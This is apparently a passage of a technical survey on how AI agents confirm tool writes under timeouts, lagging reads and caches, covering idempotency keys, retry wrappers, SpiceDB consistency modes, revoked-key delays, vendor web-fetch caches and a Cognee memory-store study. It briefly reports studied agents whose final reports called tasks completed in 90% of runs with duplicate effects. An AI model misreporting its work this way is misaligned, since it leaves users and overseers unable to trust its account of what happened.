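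The remedy is a wrapper, a layer of code between the model and the tools. After an unclear response, the wrapper runs a verifier, a read-only check that a developer writes for each action. For an invoice, the verifier checks the invoice number and amount as well as whether the row exists, because a partial write can leave an incomplete row. The verifier returns true or false, or "unknown" if the read is inconclusive, for example because the change may not be visible yet. But a stale read looks like any other read, so a verifier that doesn't allow for lag will treat it as current and return false.

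The wrapper's algorithm works as follows:

1. It sends the action with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeat.
2. If the response is a success, it returns success.
3. If the response is a definite failure, it returns failure.
4. If the response is ambiguous, such as a timeout, it waits and then runs the verifier.
5. If the verifier returns true, it returns success.
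6. If the verifier returns unknown, it goes back to step 2 without sending anything.
7. If the verifier returns false, it sends the action again with the same key and goes back to step 2.
8. After a set number of rounds, it returns failure.

The wrapper deals only with unclear responses. Step 2 accepts a success response without any check, so the wrapper can't catch a partial write reported as a success or an acknowledged write that the database later loses.

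Step 8 is also odd. The experiment allowed one retry per action. If that means one round, the printed algorithm sends its retry in step 7 and then returns failure without reading the response. Mansoor and colleagues presumably ran code that handled this differently.

### What the wrapper changed

The first task was to create a customer record, set its status to active and send exactly one welcome message. The second was to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark that record as recorded. One small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, did both tasks 25 times each with every combination of method and fault level, for 300 runs in total. The table shows the share of runs with duplicate effects. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the wrapper had no effect.

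| Task | Faults | Blind retry | With the wrapper | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 0.050 |
| Customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 0.062 |
| Customer | High | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 0.004 |
| Invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 0.016 |
| Invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction significant in all settings, but in their figures the p-values for the customer task at low and medium fault levels are just above the usual threshold of 0.05 (at the low level, 0.0502 before rounding). Each cell had 25 runs, so 20% is only five runs. Task success differed significantly in only one of the six comparisons, the customer task at the high fault level, where it rose from 64% to 100%. On the invoice task, both methods succeeded at least 96% of the time.

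The baseline also makes the wrapper look better, because its prompt instructed the model to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The experiment doesn't show what the model would have done without those instructions.

### Why retrying did no better

A separate test compared three methods on the customer task at medium faults.

| Method | Task success | Duplicate effects |
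|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | About 58% | About 42% |
| Check, but never retry | About 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if the effect is missing | About 72% | About 28% |

The two percentages add up to about 100 in every row, which suggests that duplicates caused most of the failures. If so, retrying could do little to improve the third method's results and could make them worse. When a welcome message has gone out but isn't visible yet, the verifier returns false and the retry sends a second message. The retry can also run into a new fault. Still, the gap between 80% and 72% is small, and the paper gives neither the number of runs nor a significance test for it, so the result doesn't show that retrying is harmful.

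Duplicates appeared even when the wrapper never retried. The paper doesn't trace their source, but the model could have called the tool again itself after the wrapper reported a failure. An idempotency key should have kept that call from creating a duplicate if the simulated tools honoured keys and the new call carried the same one. The wrapper computes the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and a time interval, so a new call with slightly different wording, or in a later interval, would get a new key.

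### Lagging reads and late writes

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models in a larger simulation with six services, including email, billing and support tickets. Some reads lagged by two or three minutes, and the tool descriptions specified the lag. Li graded 25,930 runs against a record of every committed effect.

When only the response to a write was lost, the six strongest models created duplicates in 0.5% of runs, because they usually read back before retrying. Among runs in which an agent read back after a lost response, the duplicate rate rose from 0.8% with up-to-date reads to 13.4% with lagging ones.

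The same six models did much worse when the first request timed out but took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, creating duplicates in 56% of runs. In 123 runs the agent waited at least a minute before sending the request again, and all 123 ended in duplicates. Nearly all of these agents had waited out the documented lag, but they started counting when they got the timeout error.

Suppose the shop's agent tries to email an invoice and the request times out after 30 seconds. The mail service sends the email 90 seconds after the request, and the email takes another 120 seconds to appear in search. The agent waits 120 seconds after the timeout and searches at 150 seconds. It finds nothing, because the first email won't appear until 210 seconds, so it sends the invoice again.

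Li proves that no amount of checking can rule out duplicates. The proof compares a case where the first request is lost with one where it takes effect after a long delay. An agent that always finishes the task within a time T must resend the request by then in the first case. If the delay in the second case is longer than T plus the read lag, every read up to time T returns the same result in both cases. The agent therefore resends the request in the second case too, and the customer gets two invoices.

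Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With the fixed 90-second delay, a wrapper that assumed a two-minute limit and also allowed for the read lag avoided duplicates in 99% of runs. When Li drew delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a wrapper that assumed a one-hour limit still created duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

Li also tested a wrapper modelled on the one by Mansoor and colleagues, but without idempotency keys. It hardly changed the duplicate rates of three strong models (from 20% to 22%, 23% to 23% and 26% to 27%) and lowered that of a weaker model from 40% to 35%. The strong models were already checking before they retried, which suggests that much of the earlier improvement came from comparing the wrapper with an agent told not to check.

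A more elaborate wrapper made one strong model, GPT-6 Sol, perform worse. Once told that the wrapper would verify before any identical retry, the model asked a human operator for help less often, and its duplicate rate with late writes rose from 50% to 71%, because the wrapper's check couldn't detect a request in progress either.

Agents created duplicates in 13% of cases when a service offered no way to read back, compared with 31% when reads lagged and 28% when they were up to date. Without a read, agents usually asked the operator. Li concludes that a read that can't show lagging or unfinished writes is worse than no read. That conclusion depends on a single service without a read and on a simulated operator who always knew the truth and answered within 15 minutes.

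The agents seldom reported what had gone wrong. In Li's main experiment, the agent's final report described the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

Agents can also fail to retry when they should. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, Retinraj (2026) ran 576 episodes in which the first write had never happened. The task asked for exactly one invoice, ticket or payment, and two GPT models completed it in only 39 episodes. In a follow-up, Retinraj added a sentence explaining that "exactly one" meant the final effect, not the number of attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol went from 0 to 144 successes out of 144, and GPT-6 Luna from 10 to 132. But when Li deleted a similar instruction, which asked for every action to happen exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in cases that a read-back could have resolved.

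### What an idempotency key protects against

AWS's client token is an idempotency key. When a server recognises a key from an earlier request, it returns the first outcome instead of repeating the action.

This makes a false alarm nearly harmless. If a lagging search doesn't show the agent's invoice email and the agent sends it again with the same key, the customer still gets only one email. A key would also preserve the colleague's correction to the customer's address, made between the agent's two writes, because the server wouldn't apply the second write. When Li let every write accept a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs with faults, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late-write repeats that reused the original key created a duplicate. Duplicates occurred when agents had sent the first attempt without a key or had changed the key for the retry, for example by adding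 "-retry1".

Models can also pick the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave three models a timeout, a "not found" result that might be stale, and the original request's key. All three retried with that key in all or nearly all cases. When the prompt also included a second, invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna used the right key in only 10 of 40 cases, used the wrong one in 11 and left the task unresolved in 19. The other two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, made no mistakes. It is safer for the software around the model to store and attach the key.

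Preventing duplicate writes also depends on how the server handles keys. Retinraj simulated a service that looks for a key only when a request arrives and doesn't reserve it while the request is in progress. A retry can then overtake the delayed original, and both take effect. In the simulation, allowing a retry only after a read showed that the first write was absent prevented this, but not when the read was stale.

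Keys also expire. Under a draft internet standard summarised in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), each server sets how long it keeps a key, and clients should not rely on the key after that. If an agent resumes a task the next day, its old key may no longer prevent a duplicate.

A key doesn't protect against a false confirmation, because the agent sees the new value and has no reason to send the write again. Even repeating the write as a precaution may not help. In the design of *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a tool that receives a repeated key within 24 hours returns the stored result of the first call and doesn't run again. Suppose the shop's database loses an order in a failover, but the tool's stored results survive. If the agent repeats the order with the same key, it gets the original success response, but the order is still missing. *Evidence-Guided Recovery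 for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a response can describe a past execution without proving anything about the present state.

The agent would have to use a new key to replace the order, which gives up the protection against duplicates, so it should first confirm that the order is gone. Storing the key in the same transaction as the order, as FoundationDB recommends for deposits, avoids the problem.

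*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) shows that an agent with idempotency keys still needs to read back its writes. Xu crashed a program right after its writes had taken effect. With keys but no check of the target system, the program created no duplicates, but in all 100 known cases it couldn't determine whether the write had worked. With the check, it could determine this every time.

### Checks at the moment of writing

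A condition on the write can prevent duplicates without a key. Xu also tested simpler programs that resent requests after a lost or delayed response, with no protection against repeats. They duplicated every alert and every ticket update, but none of the status changes that required a particular earlier status. The first attempt had already changed the status, so the server rejected the second.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of condition for allowing a write. A version check allows the write only if the record still has the version number that the agent read. The other kind checks the facts that make the action safe. In one example, an agent has read that a data snapshot is at version 17 and has passed validation, and is about to promote the snapshot (put it into use).

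| Change before the agent's write | Version check | Check of the relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, and the version becomes 18 | Blocks the write | Blocks the write |
| An audit field changes, and the version becomes 18 | Blocks the write | Allows the write |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere, and the version stays at 17 | Allows the write | Allows the write |

The experiments used sixteen such operations built on PostgreSQL, including restarting a job, deleting a file and granting a role. In the main test, a script proposed the correct action 3,520 times for each method. In 1,600 of these trials, another program made the action unsafe just before the write, and in another 1,600 it made a harmless change.

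| Method | Unsafe writes, of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Safe completions, of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Version check within the write | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Relevant facts checked within the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

A separate check before the write was no better than no check, because the test placed every change between the check and the write. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with the separate check, while up to 66% were unsafe without a check in one busy setting. But the program in that test checked immediately before writing. If an agent reads in one tool call and writes in the next, the gap between check and write includes the time the model takes to respond.

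The version number has to come from software, not from the model. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposals from three small open models, each of which included the version number the model expected. Checks against that number let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of cases. In 44% of its proposals, one model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen. If another program's change brought the record to the wrong number the model had given, the write went through. When the software recorded the version at the time of the read, no unsafe writes got through.

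Checking the relevant facts works only if the developer has listed all of them. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval or a newer snapshot already in use. Checking the facts missed all five. The version check stopped the three that changed the record itself, but missed the two that changed other tables.

In one of these two cases, the agent deleted a file just after another program had added a reference to it in a different table. Adding a search for references to the delete command prevented unsafe deletions only if the other program had already committed. If it committed while the deletion was under way, all 100 deletions were still unsafe. Making both programs lock the file's record first reduced the number of unsafe deletions to zero.

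An agent must decide whether to retry a blocked write, just as it must after a timeout. The researchers tested four small models on 1,839 blocked writes that were unsafe to repeat. The models retried 48% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown data from a replica. The rate fell to 27% when they were shown the current data instead. It fell to 5% when they were shown the current data and told that a required condition had failed, and to 2% when they were also told which condition.

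## A permission check answered from a cache

Applications check who may open a document far more often than anyone changes those permissions, so permission systems rely heavily on caches. SpiceDB, an open-source permission system from AuthZed, is modelled on Google's Zanzibar. It stores relationships, such as "Marta is a viewer of the price list", and uses them to work out what each person may do. Suppose Marta, a freelance designer, finishes her work for the shop, and the agent deletes the relationship that let her open the supplier price list. The agent gets a success response, but when it then checks whether she can still view the list, SpiceDB may return yes.

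### The five-second snapshot

In its default mode, `minimize_latency`, SpiceDB answers from a recent snapshot of its database. Checks that use the same snapshot can share cached results. According to AuthZed's *Read-After-Write Consistency*, the setting `--datastore-revision-quantization-interval`, five seconds by default, mainly determines how long a change can go unseen. As a simplified example, if SpiceDB is using a snapshot from 12:00:00 and the agent removes Marta's access at 12:00:02, a check at 12:00:03 still returns yes. At 12:00:05 SpiceDB moves to a newer snapshot, and the next check returns no.

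Two other settings can lengthen the wait, so an agent that pauses for exactly five seconds may still check too early. A shorter interval makes changes visible sooner but puts more load on the database.

The caller can choose a different mode for each request.

| Mode | Data behind the answer | Answer one second after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| `minimize_latency` | A recent snapshot of SpiceDB's choosing | Possibly yes |
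| `at_least_as_fresh` | Data at least as new as a token | No, if the token came from the removal |
| `at_exact_snapshot` | Data from the token's exact moment | No, if the token came from the removal |
| `fully_consistent` | Every change committed before the check began | No |

SpiceDB's freshness token is called a ZedToken. SpiceDB returns one with each write, and the agent's tool can send it with the next check so that SpiceDB can still use cached data that is new enough. The `fully_consistent` mode needs no token, but it bypasses the cache, which makes checks slower and adds load. AuthZed considers this mode a good choice for low-volume administrative work, which includes an agent checking one removal.

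A token from before the removal isn't enough for this check. AuthZed's *What is a ZedToken?* explains that with `at_least_as_fresh`, a token sets only a lower limit on freshness, so a very old one has almost no effect. Using the old token with `at_exact_snapshot` is worse, because the check will return yes until SpiceDB deletes the old data, and then it will return a "Snapshot Expired" error. AuthZed recommends this mode only for paging through a list of results within a short time.

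If a `fully_consistent` check still returns yes, the cache isn't the cause. The agent may have deleted the wrong relationship, or Marta may also belong to a group that can view the list.

### Removing access and granting it

After a removal, a permission check in the default mode can return a stale yes. An agent would be wrong to conclude from this that the removal failed, since SpiceDB has stored it. But the stale yes is dangerous if the shop's website also checks permissions in the default mode, because the website can get the same answer and let Marta in. A `fully_consistent` check at that moment correctly shows that the removal worked, but the agent would be wrong to report that Marta is already locked out.

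AuthZed's *Consistency is the Key to Performance and Safety* (2024) argues that a few seconds' delay is usually harmless. Marta could have read the price list just before she lost access, so she learns nothing new by reading the same list again. Harm comes if a colleague adds new prices at 12:00:03 and Marta opens the list at 12:00:04, when the website may still be using the snapshot from 12:00:00. The Zanzibar paper calls such a user a "new enemy".

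To prevent this, the website can request a ZedToken whenever someone changes the list, store the token with the list and send it with each later check. SpiceDB then can't answer from a snapshot older than the new prices, and any snapshot that recent includes Marta's removal, even if the website has no record of it.

That method doesn't help if Marta tries to delete the list, because deleting it does harm even if its contents haven't changed. For that check, the website should use `fully_consistent` or send the token from the removal.

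After the agent grants a new colleague access, a stale cached check usually returns "no", which keeps the colleague out for a few seconds. This is mostly a nuisance, but it becomes dangerous if the agent decides that the grant failed and tries something broader, such as making the colleague an administrator. Once the cache updates, the colleague has far more access than intended.

A stale answer can also match the intended result by chance. Suppose Marta has no access at 12:00:00, a colleague grants it by mistake at 12:00:01, and the agent tries to remove it at 12:00:02 but deletes the wrong relationship. A check at 12:00:03 uses the snapshot from before the grant and returns no. The agent reports that Marta has no access, although she will have it as soon as SpiceDB moves to the next snapshot.

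### Deleted keys that still work

A credential record can be up to date while the servers that enforce it are behind. Amazon's access-management service, IAM, has a control plane, which takes changes, and data planes, which decide whether to allow each request. AWS says that a single control plane in Virginia serves all its commercial regions, and that every region has a data plane that is essentially a read-only copy. An agent could delete an access key, list the account's keys and find it gone while a data plane elsewhere still accepts it.

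AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns that changes take time to become visible everywhere and that caching can add to the delay. It advises customers to verify that a change has spread before production work depends on it, but gives no time limit.

Programs use Google API keys to identify themselves to services such as Maps and Gemini. Joe Leon of the security company Aikido measured how long these keys keep working after they are deleted. In each of ten trials over two days, he deleted a key and kept sending requests with it until they had failed for several minutes. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* reports that the last successful request came between about 8 and 23 minutes after the deletion. Google's console had already stopped listing the key and displayed a message that it could no longer be used.

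Other kinds of credential stopped working much sooner. Leon also cites Eduard Agavriloae's 2025 research on AWS access keys. The table adds delays from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* and AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*, which covers Amazon's encryption key service.

| Change | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes, median 16 | Leon's ten trials |
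| Delete a newer Gemini API key | About 1 minute | Leon's test |
| Delete a Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Leon's test |
| Delete an AWS access key | 4 seconds | Agavriloae's research |
| Change a Google Cloud access policy | Typically about 2 minutes, sometimes longer | Google's documentation |
| Change a Google Cloud group's members | Several minutes, potentially hours | Google's documentation |
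| Change something in Amazon's KMS | Usually under a few seconds, sometimes several minutes | Amazon's documentation |

Leon cautions that his trials may not have captured the longest possible delay. Google closed his report without a fix, and he understood that it considers the delay a known property of the system. Slow removals are more dangerous than slow additions, and Google Cloud notes that removing someone from a group generally takes longer to take effect than adding someone.

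Listing the keys again won't reveal any of this. A harmless request made with the deleted key is a better test. If it succeeds, the key still works, but a rejection shows only that one server has registered the deletion. Leon recommends assuming that a Google API key takes 30 minutes to delete and watching its recorded use during that time. An agent should report that it has deleted the key and that the key may work for another half hour.

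The same gap can make a grant appear ready too soon. The blog post *AWS Roles, AWS Lambda and eventual consistency* describes a script that created a role (a set of permissions that a program can take on) and then a function that used the role on Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs. The second step failed because Lambda couldn't use the role yet. Adding Amazon's command that waits until a role exists didn't help, but a ten-second pause did. The command confirmed that the record of the role existed, not that Lambda could use it. A more useful check is to attempt the step that depends on the role and retry if it fails with that error.

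### Three cache designs

What a read-back through a cache proves depends on how new values get into the cache.

In the most common design, a program that wants the customer's address looks in the cache first, and if the address isn't there, it fetches it from the database and leaves a copy in the cache. A write goes to the database, so an older copy can stay in the cache until it expires or someone deletes it. OpenFGA, a permission system similar to SpiceDB, has this problem in its low-latency mode, where a check made immediately after a write may miss the change if the answer comes from the cache.

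Many programs delete the cached copy after each write, but the old address can still end up back in the cache. Another program may have fetched it just before the write and cached it just after the deletion. The agent will then read the old address until that copy expires.

In the second design, often called write-through, the software updates both the cache and the database before reporting success, so a read-back normally returns the right value. The cache and the database can differ if one update fails, for instance if the software puts the new address in the cache, the database rejects it and the cached copy stays. They can also differ if another program changes the database directly.

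In the third design, called write-back or write-behind, the software updates the cache, reports success and sends the change to the database later. An operating system's page cache works this way, and so did the shop's cache that returned an address with a postcode too long for the database.

| Design | Typical error | What the new value proves when the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Filled on read | Old value after a successful write | The database has returned the new value |
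| Written together with the database | Usually none, but the two can differ if one update fails | The cache has the new value, and the database should |
| Written first, database later | New value although the write never reaches the database | Only that the cache has the new value |

The same read-back can therefore be strong evidence in one system and nearly worthless in another, depending on how the cache is filled. If programs fill it only by reading, the new address must have come from the database, either on this read or on someone else's earlier one. A tool's description seldom includes this detail, so a developer who adds a cache should put it there or give the agent a way to read from the database itself.

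### How a check before the write spoils the check after it

Careful agents often check before they write, for example to make sure that a record doesn't exist yet. If the cache fills on read, this check can cause a false alarm after the write. The first check leaves "not found" in the cache, the agent creates the record, and the second check returns the cached "not found". Without the first check, the second would probably have gone to the database and found the record.

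The domain name system has an explicit rule for this. Suppose the shop wants a new address, `returns.shop.example`. At 10:00 the agent looks it up to make sure nobody is using it. Its resolver, the server that looks up names for it, queries the domain's own name servers, which reply that the name doesn't exist. This negative answer includes the domain's SOA record, which contains general settings for the domain. The resolver may keep the negative answer for the SOA record's own lifetime or for a value inside the record called the minimum, whichever is shorter.

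If the lifetime is 3,600 seconds and the minimum is 900, the resolver can keep returning "no such name" until 10:15. When the agent adds the name at 10:02 and looks it up at 10:03, the domain's own servers already have it, but the resolver still returns the old answer. A customer whose resolver never looked up the name can use it immediately, while anyone who shares the agent's resolver may have to wait because of the agent's first check. Giving the new name a short lifetime doesn't help, because the SOA record sets the time limit on the negative answer.

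Cloudflare's KV store keeps cached copies of data in many places around the world. According to the programming lesson *Design for eventual consistency*, a write is visible immediately at the location that performs it, while other locations may return an old value for up to 60 seconds. KV also caches missing values, so a location that recently failed to find a key may keep returning nothing for a while after someone creates it. If an agent's tool calls run in different locations, the agent can look for a setting in one, create it from another and then fail to find it in the first.

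The lesson advises against repeating the read, because more reads only return the same cached answer faster. The growing pauses that AWS recommends for EC2 would help only once they outlast the cached copy. An agent can avoid the problem by bypassing the cache for both checks, for instance by querying the domain's own name servers. It can also skip the first check and use a create operation that fails if the record already exists, which leaves no gap between the check and the write.

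The lesson also suggests storing a version number or timestamp inside the value. A reader can then recognise an old copy, though a missing value has no version number or timestamp to inspect.

### Caches in agents' web tools

An agent that edits a page on the shop's website may check the result with a web-fetching tool from the model's vendor. Several of these tools can return a saved copy of the page, so the agent may see the old text after a successful edit.

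Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that the tool caches results and may not return the latest version of the content. Each result includes a `retrieved_at` field, which Anthropic describes as the time the content was retrieved. If that time is earlier than the edit, the result can't show whether the edit took effect. By August 2026, Anthropic had documented a `use_cache` setting that developers can turn off to force a new fetch. It is on by default and requires tool version 20260309 or later.

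Web developers often bypass a cache by adding a meaningless ending to a page's address, so the cache treats it as a new page. Claude can't do this by itself with Anthropic's tool because, for security, the tool accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in a user's message or a search result.

A writer at the Japanese company Classmethod seems to have run into this cache in July 2026. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026) describes how Claude reported that a new kind of table in Slack messages could have at most 101 rows and 10,000 characters. Slack's documentation gave limits of 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Claude linked to the right page but repeated the old figures even after the writer switched models and had it investigate again. The writer considers the cache the most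 likely cause but didn't prove it. If the cache was the cause, switching models couldn't help, because each model read the same saved copy. The writer also found no way to turn off the cache in Anthropic's chat application.

Other vendors' tools have different defaults. The table draws on OpenAI's *Web search*, OpenAI's *Config basics* for its coding agent Codex as of May 2026, AWS's *Web Search* for its Bedrock service, and Google Cloud's *URL context*.

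| Tool | Default | Setting for a live page |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's web fetch | May return a cached copy | `use_cache: false` |
| OpenAI's web search | Live access | Already on |
| OpenAI's Codex | Cached results | `web_search = "live"` |
| Amazon Bedrock's web search | Cached copy | None yet |
| Google's URL context | Google's index first, live page only if the index lacks it | None listed |

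Because Google's tool tries the index before the live page, the result depends on the kind of edit. If the agent publishes a new page, the index probably doesn't have it yet, so the tool fetches the live page and the check works. If the agent changes a price on a years-old page, the tool is likely to return the indexed copy with the old price. An agent that has successfully checked several new pages this way could easily trust the tool too much when it edits an old one.

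OpenAI's and Amazon's tools both have a setting called `external_web_access`, which is on by default. In OpenAI's tool it allows live access, but as of August 2026 Amazon's tool returned only indexed and cached content, even for customers who had also granted the permission that the setting requires. A developer who moves an agent from OpenAI's tool to Amazon's could therefore lose live read-backs without changing the request.

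According to OpenAI, cached pages also reduce Codex's exposure to prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions on a live page to manipulate the model. Codex switches to live results by default when the user gives it full access to the computer. OpenAI advises against using results from ChatGPT's cached mode, called offline web search, as proof that a source was current, and notes that they may not include the time the page was saved.

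A coding agent can often avoid the vendor's cache by requesting the page from the command line with a program like curl. The website may also have its own cache, so the agent could still get the old price. If that happens, some customers are probably seeing the old price too, and the agent can check whether its edit was saved by reading the page's text from the publishing system.

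## A memory store for agents that publishes an update in stages

An agent's memory service can return the old and new values in the same answer, because it reads from several stores and an update reaches them one at a time. A stale cache usually returns just one old value.

A language model by itself retains nothing between conversations, so developers often give agents a memory service, a program that stores text and later finds the relevant parts. Suppose the shop's agent saves a note about a supplier's contact: "Alice lives in Seattle. Alice works at Company X." The service keeps the note and derives other items from it, such as a summary and separate facts about her city and employer. When the agent later looks up Alice, it gets a mixture of the note and the derived items.

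Cognee, an open-source memory service, uses three kinds of database, which Cognee's documentation describes as follows.

| Store | Contents |
|---|---|
| Relational | Documents, the chunks of text they consist of, and where each piece came from |
| Vector | Embeddings, lists of numbers that let Cognee find text with a similar meaning |
| Graph | People, places and other entities, and the relationships between them |

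Some information is in more than one store, and a "hybrid" search combines results from the vector and graph stores. If Alice moves to San Francisco and joins Company Y, one edit to the note requires changes in all three stores.

### The order of publication

Qiu and Chen (2026), in *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory*, examined how Cognee makes these changes. By default, Cognee compares the new text with the stored text and replaces only the affected chunks:

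1. It stages the new source text.
2. It writes the new content to the graph and vector stores.
3. It withdraws the old chunks.
4. It publishes the document's master record, which Cognee calls the Data record.

Between steps 2 and 3, a search can find both versions. In one run, a single answer contained both the Seattle and San Francisco passages, attributed to the same document, and a mix of old and new relationships.

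The update is still running at this point, but an agent that checks this answer for "San Francisco" will conclude that it worked, and one that checks whether "Seattle" has gone will conclude that it didn't. An agent that waits for Cognee's success response before it reads shouldn't see this mixture from its own update. It could still see it if its request times out, and so could another agent that asks about Alice during the update.

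Cognee sometimes rebuilds everything it has derived from a document, for example when the caller supplies a custom extraction prompt. During a rebuild, it removes the old derived content before it creates the new content. A read in between can return an incomplete answer, which could lead an agent to think the document was lost.

### How often answers conflicted

The main study had 600 runs, each with a fresh copy of the stores. In 320 runs, Qiu and Chen controlled exactly when a read and an update overlapped. In another 200, reads arrived at about 20 per second for a minute. The remaining 80 tested failures during a full rebuild. A separate study of 160 runs tested failures during default updates.

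The 200 runs under load used two update patterns. The "spaced" pattern had three updates about 21 seconds apart, and the "burst" pattern had four within 0.3 seconds. Each row of the table covers ten runs with default updates and 12,010 scheduled requests.

| Method | Updates | Complete and consistent | Conflicting | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary read | Spaced | 11,759 | 199 | 52 |
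| Ordinary read | Burst | 11,726 | 284 | 0 |
| Read twice, use the second answer | Spaced | 8,746 | 126 | 3,138 |
| Read twice, use the second answer | Burst | 8,927 | 166 | 2,917 |

With ordinary reads, about 1.7% of requests returned a conflict in the spaced pattern and 2.4% in the burst pattern. These percentages depend heavily on how often the store is updated, and more frequent updates would raise them. The ten spaced runs contained 30 updates, which averaged about seven conflicting answers each, roughly the number of reads that arrive in a third of a second.

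Full rebuilds produced no conflicting answers, but ordinary reads returned an incomplete answer or an error for 325 requests in the spaced pattern and 469 in the burst pattern.

The workload was artificial. Only one document changed, each update replaced one chunk, and fixed rules, rather than a language model, extracted the facts. A model would take longer, which would probably lengthen the gap during a full rebuild, when the old content is already gone. The runs show that conflicts occur without anyone forcing the timing, but they don't measure how often conflicts occur in ordinary use of Cognee.

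Across all the runs under load, Qiu and Chen could determine how current 223,245 answers were. None lagged behind the latest successful update, which is reassuring for an agent that waits for its success response. In 231 answers, new content appeared before Cognee had acknowledged the update. All of this took place within a single process on one computer, so the results don't show how replicas would behave.

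### Reading a second time

Repeating a read that caught an update halfway may not fix the answer. Qiu and Chen tested this in 20 controlled runs. In each run, they paused a read after it had retrieved the old passage but before it had collected the related facts from the graph, and let the update start. Then they repeated the whole read. The second answer conflicted every time, because Cognee still hadn't finished publishing the update.

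The 20 runs used the same forced timing, so they show that a second read can fail but don't measure how often it does. When the update started first and paused after its first change to the graph or vector store, both reads returned a complete, consistent answer with the old city in all 20 runs.

Under load, reading twice slightly reduced the share of answered requests with a conflict, from 1.7% to 1.4% in the spaced pattern and from 2.4% to 1.8% in the burst pattern. But the extra work overloaded the service, which rejected about a quarter of all requests. Even with no updates, it rejected 2,929 of 12,010 requests.

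Comparing the two answers wouldn't reliably expose the problem either, because two reads between steps 2 and 3 can return the same mixture. Pausing between the reads would help if the update finishes in the meantime, but not if it has failed.

### Complete new content and an old master record

In the study of failed default updates, Qiu and Chen injected an error into 80 of the 160 runs, either just after step 2 or just after step 3. The other 80 ran without one for comparison. They read from the store immediately after each failure and again 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds later. Each combination of method and failure point had ten runs, which gave 50 reads.

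| Point of failure | Graph and vector content | Master record | Ordinary reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 2 | Old and new | Old | All 50 conflicted |
| After step 3 | New | Old | All 50 were complete, consistent and new |

Reading twice gave the same results. Neither state corrected itself while the researchers were watching.

A failure after step 3 causes a false confirmation. Suppose the shop's agent gets an error from its update and checks the store before retrying. It finds San Francisco in the passage, the summary and the facts, and concludes that the update worked after all. The master record still has Seattle, and a later rebuild from that record would presumably bring Seattle back.

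Cognee's documentation suggests inspecting an update with a search query or a picture of the graph. Both would have looked right, because they show the derived content and the error was in the master record. Asking for other parts of the same answer wouldn't have revealed the error either, since every part was new.

The agent should have sent the update again. When Qiu and Chen did this, at least 15 seconds after the failure, the first retry repaired the store in all 80 runs, and every read after it was complete and correct. Cognee carried out each retry as a full rebuild and gave the reason `chunks_not_tiling`, which means the stored chunks no longer fitted together into the stored text. Cognee's comparison of the chunks with the text had therefore detected a mismatch that a search couldn't show. In the 80 runs without an injected error, the retry returned "unchanged".

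This makes a repeated update a better check than a search. Repeating an update is also less likely to create a duplicate than repeating an email or payment, because Cognee's update function replaces one existing document and never creates a new one. The main risk is that the agent overwrites a change somebody else has made since. A rebuild also takes time, and it costs money if a real model extracts the facts.

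Failures during a full rebuild were easier to notice. All 50 ordinary reads after such a failure returned incomplete answers, and running the rebuild again restored the content. The injected errors were ordinary exceptions that Cognee could handle, so the study doesn't show what a sudden crash of the whole process would leave behind. The study tested version 1.6.2. Cognee (2026) changed version 1.6.8 so that documents already finished keep their content when the process that builds the graph fails.

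### A lock and a generation number

Qiu and Chen built two protections against mixed answers. Both last from the read's first query until the service has assembled the full answer, because ending earlier would leave the later queries unprotected.

One is a lock that any number of reads can hold at once. An update has to wait until they finish, and then it gets exclusive access to the store. New reads queue behind a waiting update. If a read about Alice is under way when the agent's update arrives, the read uses Seattle throughout, and the update starts after it finishes.

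The other protection uses a generation number and lets reads and updates overlap. It adapts a method from the Linux kernel, which Linux kernel documentation's *Sequence counters and sequential locks* recommends for data that programs seldom write, such as the system time. An even number means that the store is stable, and an odd one that an update is in progress. For example:

1. A read notes the number, 6, and retrieves the Seattle passage.
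2. An update starts and raises the number to 7.
3. The read finishes, finds 7 instead of 6, and discards its answer.
4. The update succeeds and raises the number to 8.
5. The read starts again, finds 8 both before and after, and returns San Francisco throughout.

The read makes up to eight attempts within its original time limit.

Under load with default updates, all 24,020 requests got a complete and consistent answer with each protection. In the burst pattern, the time within which 95% of reads finished averaged 1,475 milliseconds with the generation number and 1,185 with the lock, a difference of 290 milliseconds (95% confidence interval 48 to 562). The same measure for updates was 109 milliseconds shorter with the generation number, because updates didn't have to wait for reads. With spaced updates, the difference for reads was too small to distinguish from chance.

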